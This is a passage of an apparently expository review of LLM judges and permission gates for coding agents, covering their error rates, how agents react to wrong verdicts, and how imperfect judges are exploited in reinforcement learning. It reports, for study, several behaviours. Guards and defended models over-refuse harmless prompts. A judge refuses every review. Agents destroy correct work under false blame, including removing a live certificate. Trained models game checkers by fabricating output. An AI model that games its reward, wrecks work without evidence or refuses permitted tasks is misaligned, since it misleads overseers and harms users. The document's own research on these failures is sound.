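A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of these misses had another cause. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products, including Alibaba's Qwen Code. By then, Codex's default judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model.

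| Product | Agent | Judge | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three judges blocked forbidden actions at a significantly different rate from permitted ones. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files for certain tickets, while the benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files.

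The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. False acceptance fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and false rejection fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Most of the misses therefore occurred because the judges did not know the limits, rather than because they ignored them. Claude Code's judge is still partly at fault, because it was instructed to treat anything the user had not authorised as forbidden. Following that instruction strictly would have blocked more of the forbidden actions, though perhaps more of the permitted ones as well.

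Even when given the rules, Codex's judge made a different error: it allowed some actions that it had recognised as unauthorised. It rates authorisation and risk separately, and in one run it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions low for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

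### Block rates in other products

Companies mostly publish how often their gates block actions, not how often the blocks are wrong. Cursor's gate blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, according to Gomes and McPeak, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, the reviewer denies 7 of 720 actions, or about 1%. Anthropic reported in August that about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May at the payroll company Gusto had included a denial.

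These rates cannot be used to rank the products, because each product sends different actions to its judge. A gate that raised only false alarms could deny actions at the same rate as Gusto's, so Gusto's denials do not by themselves show that the gate is "doing real work", although Anthropic presents them as evidence of this.

Yang and colleagues compare false rejections more fairly. In banking and workplace-chat tasks, Claude Code blocked about 12% of authorised actions, Qwen Code 13% and Codex 0.7%. Claude Code's rate was about thirty times the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its employees' work. One likely reason is that its gate by default treats little outside the user's code repository as trusted, so it treats sending a payment or a message as suspicious. Codex's low rate is less impressive because its judge also allowed 93% of forbidden actions in the maintenance tasks.

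### Harmless text with alarming words

The effect of surface features is easiest to see in guard models, which are usually small models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. They mostly judge text rather than an agent's actions, but researchers can test them on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" meaning to end a computer process. The paper's guard model wrongly flagged 4.80% of such prompts.

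*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing one, two or three trigger words (words common in attacks). The Granite guard flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one trigger word (1.8%) and 12 of 113 with three (10.6%). Flags from Qwen3Guard rose from none to 4, and those from Llama Guard 4 rose from none to 3. Because every prompt was harmless, the increase suggests that the models were reacting to the words, though the counts are small.

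ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts. But *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on a wider range of material and found that ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. A model that passes a trigger-word test may therefore still raise other false alarms.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions can produce the same reaction. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested such models on 61 harmless samples. Models trained with a defence called StruQ refused 70–71% of them, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace" when comparing files. Models trained with another defence, SecAlign, refused 3–7% of samples with trigger words in ordinary contexts, but 45–65% when the text was also about security. These models were performing tasks, not judging other agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

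The source of an action's details can also mislead a guard. Some guards estimate how much a tool result influenced an action, since hostile instructions often arrive in tool results. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) kept an authorised action the same but took one of its details from a legitimate tool result instead of from the user. The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, and on average this harmless change moved it more than removing the authorisation did. Such a guard would score an agent as more suspicious for looking up an address before sending a message, even if the user had asked it to look the address up.

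### Safe code that resembles unsafe code

Models that review code for security faults have a similar problem, because faulty code and its repaired version can look almost the same. A function that opens a web address may be unsafe until a programmer adds one line that checks the address. The repaired function still opens the address, so a model that reacts to this operation will flag both versions.

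*Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) measured this with a system of several cooperating models. The system flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable functions and 86 of 102 repaired ones, so its J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) was about −0.02. The paper argues that false alarms do less harm than missed faults, but a system that flagged every function would catch all the faults and be about as informative.

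Larger models also flag too much. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15–46% of safe code samples, while a specialised security model flagged 9.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each called 103 of the 150 samples vulnerable.

In whole projects, the reviewer has to follow data from one part of the program to another. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that tools often reported a fault even though code along the path had already made the data safe. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that information outside the code, such as the author's identity and the description of a change, often biases models' security verdicts.

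### Whether stronger judges rely less on appearance

Most of these studies cannot answer this, because they test a single judge or compare unrelated models. A few do vary the judge's strength.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports results for twelve open models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The models have 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The share of pairs in which a model called both versions vulnerable ranged from 1% to 99%, with no consistent relation to size. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, it fell from 99% for the smallest model to 17% for the largest, but it was 80% for the 36-billion-parameter Hermes model and 12% for an 8-billion-parameter one. J, calculated from the published shares, is between −0.02 and 0.03 for all twelve. The models differed greatly in how often they raised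 a flag, but hardly any could tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

Among the larger models in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, the stronger member of each family flagged slightly less code. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60% of samples and Gemini 3 Flash 69%, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 69%. The two Claude models differ by only six samples.

In *AgentTrust*, Yang found that even the smallest model judging agents' commands caught the intent-dependent attacks that fixed rules missed. Stronger judges caught no more of these attacks but raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that a capability gap would mainly cause false rejections, at least when the judge has the information it needs. However, Yang used collected examples rather than traffic from a working product.

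On the maintenance tasks, however, misses increased when Yang and colleagues sent each product's recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from the same company. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the misses in Codex from 77 to 82 out of 84. Using a larger Qwen model raised those in Qwen Code from 25 to 26 out of 35.

When Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 as the judge in Claude Code, it refused all 197 requests for a second look. Claude Code blocks an action when its judge gives no verdict, so the drop in misses from 10 to 1 out of 24 may not reflect better judgment. The refusals also raised the number of wrong blocks in the banking and chat tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

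Nine models judged the same recorded actions under the same instructions. They allowed between 29% and 87% of forbidden actions, and the model that allowed the fewest also blocked 30% of permitted ones. When the requests stated the missing rules, every model allowed fewer forbidden actions, and the average share allowed fell from 58% to 9%. On these tasks, telling the judge what the user had authorised reduced errors far more reliably than choosing a stronger judge.

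## What an agent does after a wrong verdict

An agent that has fixed the password fault tries to run its login tests against a server called `prod-copy`. The developer set up this server as a disposable copy, but the gate mistakes it for a live system because of its name and blocks the command. The refusal and the judge's reason then enter the agent's context (the text the model reads before choosing its next step) in place of the test results.

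The agent can respond in four ways, each of which has a drawback and no benefit because the original command was sound. It can find another route, such as testing against a simulated server. This usually takes little effort, but the simulation may behave differently from the real server and hide a fault. It can repeat or reword the command, which requires another verdict from a judge that will probably make the same mistake. It can abandon the step and hand over an untested patch. Or it can ask the developer, who may answer in seconds or leave the agent idle until the next morning.

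### Instructions and limits after a denial

Codex tells a blocked agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution, and Claude Code gives a similar instruction. This is sensible when the denial is correct, but when it is wrong, the instruction rules out some of the easiest ways to recover. The agent may also have no safer alternative to try, because the blocked action was already safe.

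Users of OpenAI's Codex can approve a denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again. If the reviewer times out, Codex sends the agent a message that the timeout does not prove the action unsafe.

In *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, the developer chooses in advance how the agent responds when it is denied access. The agent can ask the user for permission, suggest a workaround, or keep retrying while the system sets the permissions automatically.

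An agent may also give up when a simple fix is available. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic gates, describes an airline customer who confirmed a booking. The agent's first attempt to book failed because of a data-format error, and the gate blocked the second because the policy requires a confirmation immediately before each booking. The agent could presumably have asked the customer to confirm again, but it transferred the customer to a human. Whether the block was wrong is debatable, since a retry can differ from what the customer approved.

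Sometimes an agent has no way to get past a wrong verdict. One draft gate in *NOMOS* blocked two customer-lookup tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, but the agent needed those tools to authenticate the customer. The system found and repaired this deadlock. The same pattern occurred in 4 of 53 draft rules for the retail tasks.

The products also limit repeated denials. Anthropic says Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but the limits also cap the time an agent can waste when a judge keeps making the same mistake.

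### How many needless detours

Anthropic estimates the cost of a false block at "a single retry", after which the agent usually finds another way. The total then depends on the false rejection rate, which Anthropic measured at 0.4% for its full gate and 8.5% for the quick filter alone. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, all of them sound:

200 × 0.004 = 0.8 needless detours

200 × 0.085 = 17 needless detours

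If each detour took two minutes, the full gate would waste less than two minutes and the quick filter about half an hour. The filter would also come close to the limit of twenty blocks. If its errors are independent, the filter has about a one in four chance of reaching that limit in a session where the agent did nothing wrong.

The errors are probably correlated. A judge that mistakes `prod-copy` for a live system is likely to block the next command that uses it. If every false block had a 50% chance of being followed by another, a quarter of first blocks would start a run of three, which would stop the agent. An average of 0.8 detours could therefore mean no trouble in most sessions and a complete stop in a few.

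### What the published recovery rates measure

Inside OpenAI, Codex continues and finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, according to Trębacz and colleagues. This rate includes both correct and wrong denials. If the agent finds a safer route after a correct denial, the gate has prevented harm, whereas after a wrong denial the agent has lost some time. The agent might also recover less often from wrong denials, because it is looking for a safer version of an action that was already safe.

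OpenAI's figures are only weak evidence of how many denials are wrong. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved, so its false rejection rate on that sample would be 0.9% if all those user approvals were correct. But users approve nearly everything, including some they should refuse.

For Cursor, Gomes and McPeak report blocks on 4% of reviewed actions and interruptions in 7% of chats. These figures are even harder to interpret, because without the number of reviewed actions per chat, the 7% is compatible with almost any recovery rate. If a typical chat has ten reviewed actions, about 34% of chats would have a block, and the agent would recover without the user in most of them. If it has two, about 8% would have a block, and nearly every block would interrupt the user.

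A correct block can help an agent complete its task. In a controlled experiment in *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four fixed rules to an airline customer-service agent. The rules checked each proposed change against the database, and a blocked agent received the reason and could plan again. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% overall, and from 13.8% to 33.1% on the tasks where a rule blocked something. The agent still failed about two-thirds of its attempts at those tasks.

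Most of the gain came from one rule, whose 161 blocks were all correct. Only 5% of another rule's blocks were correct. The agent succeeded more often even with that rule in place, so it either recovered from most of the rule's wrong blocks or would have failed those attempts anyway.

### Giving up a correct answer

Wrongly rejecting an agent's finished work can do more harm than wrongly rejecting an action, because the agent may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice science questions. After each answer, a simulated judge said that it looked wrong, without giving evidence. The researchers told the models to assess the criticism and revise only if necessary.

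After one round, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, so it gave up at least a fifth of its correct answers. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell only from 98% to 93%. A judge that cited invented studies lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy from 89.6% to 68.0%, while criticism alone lowered it by about 6 points. All these models are now old, and some of the judges deliberately misled the agent, which an ordinary judge doesn't do.

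Criticism can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer, so a fair test has to count both corrections and new errors. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of cases when a user challenged a correct one. When the user challenged a wrong answer in the same way, the models corrected it in only 12.5% and 14% of cases.

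Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a formula for the net effect. Let q be the chance that the current work is correct, α the chance that another revision repairs wrong work, and β the chance that it breaks correct work. The expected change in correctness is:

(1 − q)α − qβ

The change in accuracy is negative when q is greater than α / (α + β). This threshold is about 0.23 to 0.25 for the two small models, so the challenges would lower accuracy for any model that was right more than about a quarter of the time.

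Larger models do better on this measure. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models and found that the rate of abandoning right answers and the rate of correcting wrong ones became equal at about 7 to 8 billion parameters. But equal rates still produce more new errors than corrections when the agent is usually right. If an agent is right on 80 of 100 questions and both rates are 20%, criticising every answer makes it lose 16 correct answers and fix 4 wrong ones. A strong agent can therefore lose more correct answers than a weak one to a judge that rejects too much, even if it is no easier to sway.

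An agent's resistance to a wrong verdict also depends on how the judge words it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged eleven frontier models in about 760,000 controlled trials, sometimes asserting the opposite answer and sometimes only expressing doubt. The models that best resisted one kind of challenge were not generally the ones that best resisted the other, so a test with bare rejections is a poor guide to what an agent will do when a judge gives a confident reason.

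### Damaging finished work

An agent can usually check more than a model answering a question can. It can rerun tests or read the project's history, which might protect it from a wrong verdict. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supporting evidence keeps an agent from changing finished work when that evidence can't settle a dispute about the work. In each of 365 tasks, the agent was given correct work or completed it, and was then falsely told that the work had caused a problem. The agent couldn't reach the systems containing the facts that would disprove the accusation, so it should have left the work alone and asked for the missing evidence.

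In one task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved security certificate for an error. The agent has no replacement certificate, and removing the current one takes the website's secure connection offline. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. The researchers replayed 60 connections to the site, and all of them worked before the removal and failed after it.

| Model, running in Claude Code | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
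|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% |

Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. When stronger models did damage, they had more often first found and cited the evidence for the existing work. Agents defended work they had just completed and verified in the same session less often than work that came with saved evidence, although they did slightly less damage to it on average.

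These rates don't apply directly to judges, because the accusations came from teammates, project files and misleading surroundings, and the tasks deliberately prevented the agent from checking them. An agent that can run a decisive test should do better. But authority was the most damaging kind of pressure in the accusations, and a judge that controls whether the work passes has some authority too.

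Coding agents may edit correct code even when nobody has told them it is wrong. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked agents to review proposed code changes and fix any problems in them. Five of the changes were correct, but the agents edited the code in 64–100% of runs on these, depending on the model, and one model deleted the new feature in 5 of 25 runs. When an external checker reported nothing to fix, the agents made no code edits. Wynter's company sells the checker, and many of the edits may have been harmless. Still, the instruction to fix problems seems to have been enough to make the agents look for some.

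Gao and colleagues tested false reports of failure more directly. They gave small models correct programs together with a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. One program encoded text by shifting each letter 4 places, where the earlier version had shifted it 12. Given the old report, a 7-billion-parameter model changed the 4 back to 12 every time. Across all programs, a 14-billion-parameter model broke 34 of 135 correct starting programs after an outdated report and 4 after a current one. It also broke 17 after neutral text of the same length, so part of the damage came from asking for a revision at all.

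The same model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs (89%) when the failure report was accurate. If a judge rejected every program, with an accurate report when the program was wrong and an outdated one when it was right, these rates imply that another revision would do more harm than good for any agent whose programs were right more than 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.25), or about 78%, of the time.

A judge's proposed fixes involve the same trade-off. In Farrag's experiment, the judges rejected 5.9% of correct programs and 99.2% of faulty ones. Of the fixes, 29% of those for correct programs failed the tests, and 93% of those for faulty programs passed. Suppose an agent applies every fix. If 10 of its 100 programs are faulty, the fixes repair about 9 and break 1 or 2. If only 1 is faulty, the fixes repair it but still break 1 or 2 others, so the better agent gets no benefit from an equally accurate judge.

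An agent that keeps working on correct code can break it even without a wrong verdict, so the criticism does not cause all of the damage in these experiments. *Termination Lag* (2026) followed coding agents that kept working after reaching a correct patch, and 1–8% of those runs ended with a wrong one. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model that revised its own code broke correct solutions in only 1.2% of cases according to public tests and 5.0% according to private ones. Its overall pass rate rose, so another round of revision is not harmful in itself.

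Telling an agent not to undo verified work without new, checkable evidence can reduce the damage. When Mao and colleagues tested this instruction on two models, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame reduced the share to 11%. But every accusation in this benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting valid corrections.

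### Following a wrong diagnosis

A judge can also correctly reject work but give the wrong reason. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models faulty programs with an instruction that blamed the wrong part of the code. The models usually recognised that the instruction was wrong when asked to assess it, but tended to follow it anyway when asked to repair the program. The three open models did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none.

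The researchers then continued with cases in which wrong instructions had made the program worse. They gave the models up to five more rounds of wrong instructions, then up to five rounds to repair the program on their own, using failed tests as feedback. In most cases, the models could not make the program even as good as the original faulty version. Because the researchers had selected programs that were already damaged, the experiment shows how persistent the damage can be, not how often it occurs.

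### When a false acceptance ends the task

An agent has a chance to object to a wrong rejection, but a wrong acceptance often ends the work before it can object. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a coding agent revises its patch up to five times using the results of a generated test. The agent can still submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong, but the system submits a passing patch immediately, so the agent can't overrule a false acceptance. Similarly, a wrong "met" from Claude Code's goal checker ends the loop.

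Gao and colleagues measured the cost of stopping too early by applying different stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs.

| Rule for accepting the work | Accepted work that was wrong | All runs ending in accepted, correct work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares itself finished | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| A separate 14-billion-parameter judge accepts | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The agent declares itself finished and the visible tests pass | 2.4% | 77.8% |

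The first rule usually stopped the run after one revision, and the other two after about one and a half on average. The extra revisions turned some failures into successes. The agent in these runs was a small, older model, and stronger agents may gain less from another attempt.

If the task continues after a false acceptance, the agent's later steps build on the error, often with no sign that anything is wrong. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. An agent that has wrongly cancelled a reservation may then calculate a refund for it, and each later step can be correct in itself.

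Coding projects have the same problem over longer periods. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of related requests for the same software. The most common first failure was a patch that did what the new request asked but broke something that already worked. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where this broke an existing test, the test belonged to an earlier request in the chain, so the agent had broken behaviour it had added itself. A judge that compares the patch only with the latest request could easily accept it, and the agent would then start the next request from the broken version.

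Correcting an error late can still be worthwhile. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers replayed failed coding runs and corrected the agent's false claims about the task just before it submitted its patch. The agents then took a median of 17 more steps and changed a median of 13 lines, in patches that had changed 101. The researchers estimate that such corrections would raise the share of solved tasks from 53.0% to 58.5%. Most failed runs would still fail, because the patches had other defects or the agent implemented the correction badly.

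## What wrong verdicts teach an agent in training

Within a single task, a wrong verdict can waste some of an agent's time or spoil one piece of work. In reinforcement learning, the verdict also changes the agent, so its effect carries over to later tasks. The harm depends more on whether the agent can learn to trigger the error than on how often the judge is wrong.

### How verdicts become a training signal

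Many recent studies train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and a judge or a set of tests gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. GRPO then makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and attempts with rewards below it less likely.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair the password fault and the judge accepts two. The average reward is 0.25, so each accepted attempt scores 0.75 above it and each rejected one 0.25 below. If the judge had accepted all eight or rejected all eight, every reward would equal the average and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

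### Why random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is good or bad, and not on anything else about it. Let *a* be the judge's acceptance rate on good attempts, *b* its acceptance rate on bad ones, and *s* the share of attempts that are good. The average reward is the same as the judged success rate, *b* + *s*J, where J = *a* − *b*. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of attempt gives:

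Good attempt: *a* − (*b* + *s*J) = (1 − *s*)J

Bad attempt: *b* − (*b* + *s*J) = −*s*J

With a perfect judge, J is 1 and the two results are 1 − *s* and −*s*. Random errors multiply both results by J. Training still moves in the right direction, but the training signal is weaker.

For example, if a judge accepts 80% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones, and half of the attempts are good, the average reward is 0.6. Good attempts score 0.2 above that on average, and bad ones 0.2 below. With a perfect judge the difference would be 0.5 each way, so the signal is 40% as strong, which matches J at 0.4. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, but this barely changes the comparison because the standard deviation is 0.49 with this judge and 0.50 with a perfect one.

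Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how this affects a whole training run. As long as J is above zero, random errors affect how fast the agent improves but not how good it eventually becomes. At J = 0.5 it needs about twice as many steps. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

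Real training runs are limited in length, however, so slower learning often means a worse agent. The kind of error also matters more than the formula implies. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments, the model at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### An error that the agent can learn to trigger

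Suppose now that 5 of every 100 attempts are bad in a way that this judge never notices, such as a patch that hides the password fault instead of repairing it. Another 50 attempts are good and 45 are bad in ordinary ways. The judge accepts 80% of the good attempts, 40% of the ordinary bad ones and all 5 of the others, so the average reward is 0.63. Relative to that average, the kinds of attempt score as follows:

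- good: 0.80 − 0.63 = +0.17
- ordinary bad: 0.40 − 0.63 = −0.23
- bad but always accepted: 1.00 − 0.63 = +0.37

Training therefore favours each always-accepted attempt more than twice as strongly as a good one. The judge's J over all attempts is still positive, at 0.34, so a team that measured only J would see no reason for concern.

Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness become more common. The table shows a simplified version of this process. In each round, every kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepted it in the previous round.

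| Round | Good | Ordinary bad | Always-accepted bad | Judged success rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 63% | 46% |
| 4 | 77% | 4% | 19% | 82% | 89% |
| 10 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

The agent's true success rate rises at first because the ordinary failures disappear. After round 4 it falls, while the judged rate keeps rising. By then the false acceptance rate is higher than the 80% acceptance rate on good work, so J is negative. The judge still treats each kind of attempt as it did at the start, and only the mix of attempts has changed.

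Actual training takes many small steps and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the example's round numbers don't correspond directly to anything in a real training run. The example also assumes that the agent already sometimes makes the kind of mistake the judge always accepts, because training can't reinforce a mistake the agent never makes.

### What the experiments found

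Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. But if an agent can learn to trigger false acceptances, its true performance can level off early or collapse, sometimes even when these errors are rare at the start.

Agents can learn despite many random errors in their rewards, but how many they tolerate depends on the model. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

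In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compare random errors with those of real judges. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, where running tests showed which programs worked. Randomly reversing all the results for a task up to 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty allows for a larger drop. They then replaced the tests with a judge that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The scores below are the average share of real tests passed, with a small deduction for badly formatted answers.

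| Source of the reward | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a capability gap, because the smaller judge had half as many parameters as the agent. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so the smaller one's main weakness was accepting wrong ones. With the smaller judge, the agent's real score peaked early and then fell while its judged score kept rising, as in the invented example. But Plesner and colleagues made only one run with each judge and did not identify which errors, if any, the agent had learned to exploit.

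In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems and planted an error in the checker, so they knew exactly what the models could exploit. The checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with one such word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% without the error.

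The difference came from the style of answer that went with each word. With the first word, the model kept doing the arithmetic in a slightly different tone, but with the second it switched to writing what looked like a program and made up the output. An exploitable error therefore does the most damage when the behaviour it rewards tends to replace real work. If the agent can do both, its performance may only level off, because once every attempt receives full reward, training no longer favours better answers.

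Systematic false rejections were less harmful in the same experiments. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Training was slow at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. A judge that wrongly rejects a harmless habit may similarly teach the agent to drop it, with little harm. But if a judge rejects every attempt at a kind of task, the agent can't learn it. False rejections by ordinary checkers can also lower the final result. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, correcting them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

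### A weaker and a stronger judge in the same setup

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a judge model had a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet, and the reward depended on how many the judge marked as met. The runs differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in some and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

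Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if three much stronger models all marked the criterion as unmet.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new marks, medicine | Wrong share of new marks, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

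By the end of training, about two-thirds of the apparent gains the medical model was still making with GPT-4o-mini as its judge were not real improvement. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

The experiment shows that a more accurate judge reduces exploitation, but it provides less evidence about the effect of a gap in ability between judge and agent, because GPT-4o-mini was probably no weaker than the 7-billion-parameter model it was grading. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters using the same judge, the wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Over this range, making the agent larger had no clear effect.

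The stronger judge also could not make up for flawed rubrics. After training on the medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to write longer answers that covered more points but contained more errors.

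It is unclear how far these findings apply to agents. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Few of the studies train a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several of the main results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which a judge grades the work of an agent that uses tools over many steps. Long tasks give an agent more ways to mislead a judge, but they may also leave more evidence for the judge to check.

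### Error rates go out of date

A team choosing a judge for training usually measures the judge's error rates first, on the agent's current work. In the invented example, the false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 89% by round 4, because the agent had learned to avoid the mistakes the judge catches and make the ones it misses.

The same thing happened in another test by Egashira and colleagues, which used a checker that accepted answers close to the correct number. Its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing only those on one side of the correct number. The initial error rate fell, but the final result was worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide even to which of the two checkers would do less harm.

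An agent can also raise a judge's error rates without exploiting any particular weakness. If training makes the agent more capable, its remaining failures become harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found when they compared weak and strong writers.

Exploitation may not begin at once, so a short trial run cannot rule it out. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in a judge. The trained model began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. It took longer to exploit biases that were less closely related to the task.

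*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this during training by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. If the training judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap between the two scores stays constant. If the gap widens, the model is probably learning to score well with that particular judge. But the stronger judge can also be wrong. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, models trained with judges that reason at length learned to write answers that fooled the stronger judge too, so comparing the two judges' scores would have missed the problem.

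### Choosing by judge score has a similar effect

Teams commonly run an agent several times on a task and submit the attempt that the judge scores highest, which can reward the judge's mistakes without any training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the work's true quality, the judge's bias towards it, and random noise. An attempt can come first because it is high on any of the three. If they are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, true quality accounts for only a third of the winner's lead over a typical attempt, on average.

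When the judge only accepts or rejects, extra attempts may not help once one has passed. In the first example, the judge accepts 40 of 50 good attempts and 20 of 50 bad ones, so an accepted attempt is good two-thirds of the time, however many attempts the agent makes. If the judge gives finer scores, the team can accept only higher-scoring attempts, but the benefit depends on how well the judge separates good from bad work among the highest scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result showing that small trials can't predict this.

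The same applies to choosing prompts. If a team tries fifty prompts for its agent and keeps the one with the highest judged success rate, it may end up with one that makes the agent's work look complete when it isn't. The more prompts the team tries, the more likely it is to find one that happens to make the judge overrate the agent's work.

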